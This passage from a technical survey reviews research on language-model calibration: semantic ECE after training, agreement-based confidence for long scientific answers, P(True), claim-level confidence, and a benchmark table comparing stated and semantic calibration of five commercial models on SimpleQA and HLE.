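### Training and semantic calibration

Jin and colleagues tested whether their two-level training method also improves semantic calibration. They applied it to four preference-trained models using PopQA, a set of questions about less famous people and things, then tested the models on TriviaQA. Average semantic ECE fell from 0.085 before this training to 0.067 after it.

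Nearly all the improvement came from two models. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.037 and Vicuna 7B's from 0.142 to 0.111, while those of the Llama and Olmo models changed by about 0.002 or less. Calibration-aware fine-tuning had worked well on multiple-choice questions, but here it raised the average ECE to 0.111, even with the best setting for each model. Label smoothing raised the average to 0.646.

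The two-level method does not use meaning classes during training, so any benefit to semantic calibration is indirect. Jin and colleagues also left temperature scaling out of this comparison, so the results do not show whether retraining the model works better than fitting a single temperature.

### Long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues examined whether agreement between samples is still useful when the answers are long. They generated 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, ten per prompt. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on the expert-level GPQA.

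For problems with numerical answers, the researchers grouped responses by the final number, regardless of how the model reached it. For multiple-choice questions, the model considered one option at a time and reasoned in writing about whether it was correct, so there were only two classes, correct and incorrect. The researchers compared agreement among responses with three other sources of confidence: a number the model stated, the model's probability that its own answer is true, and a method based on token probabilities. They concluded that only agreement was well calibrated.

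These results are more favourable to instruction-tuned and reasoning models than those of Nakkiran and colleagues. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because judging a single option differs from choosing among all possible answers. Müller and colleagues also rely partly on the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a badly overconfident model whose accuracy was always half its confidence. They also report ECE and calibration charts, which are better evidence of calibration.

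### Judging an answer or a claim as true

Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, and called the probability a model gives to "true" P(True). Models judged an answer better when the prompt also included several other answers sampled from the same model. These extra answers give the model some of the information that measuring agreement would provide, without a separate step for grouping the answers by meaning. P(True) was not reliably calibrated on the long answers that Müller and colleagues tested.

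Each claim in a text with many claims needs its own label. One way to estimate confidence in a claim is to sample more texts and count how many support it. Suppose that, of ten biographies of the same person, four give the birthplace as Warsaw, one gives Kraków and five don't mention it. Confidence in Warsaw is 0.4 if all ten biographies count and 0.8 if only the five that name a birthplace count.

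Claim-conditioned probability, the token-based method in the comparison by Müller and colleagues, needs no extra texts. At each token, an NLI model sorts the most likely alternatives into those that preserve the meaning and those that contradict it. If the language model writes that someone was born in 1867, a high probability for "1868" lowers confidence, but a high probability for another way of introducing the same date does not.

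Müller and colleagues multiplied the confidences of all the tokens in a response, which gives long responses lower confidence, just as multiplying token probabilities does. The method's poor calibration in their test may therefore reflect response length more than how well it works on single claims.

### Calibration on free-form benchmarks

The 2024 SimpleQA paper measured calibration by sampling answers repeatedly, grouping those with matching text, and using the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. In 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the newer grouping by meaning to five commercial models, with 50 samples per question. The table gives their results for SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. "Stated" is the ECE of the confidence the model gives as a percentage, and "semantic" is the ECE from the split-sample method.

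| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | Stated | Semantic | HLE: accuracy | Stated | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 | 15.1% | 0.792 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 | 6.9% | 0.732 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 | 5.3% | 0.814 | 0.675 |

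All five models were badly calibrated by both measures. On PopQA, the third test, semantic ECE ranged from 0.26 to 0.47. The values on HLE were high partly because the models got so few questions right. If a model with GPT-5.4's accuracy were always certain, its ECE on HLE would be 0.90, the maximum for an overconfident model with that accuracy. GPT-5.4's semantic ECE was about half that maximum, and Mistral Large's was 71% of the maximum for its own accuracy.

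Semantic ECE was lower than stated ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test. The comparison slightly favours the semantic measure, because Wang and colleagues counted replies without a readable confidence as 100% confident. One exception was Claude on SimpleQA, where its most common answer made up 83.5% of the samples on average but was right on only 48.2% of the questions. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, so asking a model for its confidence can reveal doubt that repeated sampling misses.

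Differences between the models are only approximate, because GPT-5.4 grouped the answers of all five models, including its own, and the models did not all have results for the same questions. On HLE, Claude had results for 1,486 questions and GPT-5.4 for 2,128.

The difficulty of the questions alone does not explain the overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues, who also grouped 50 samples by meaning, found that much smaller base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA when they answered directly.
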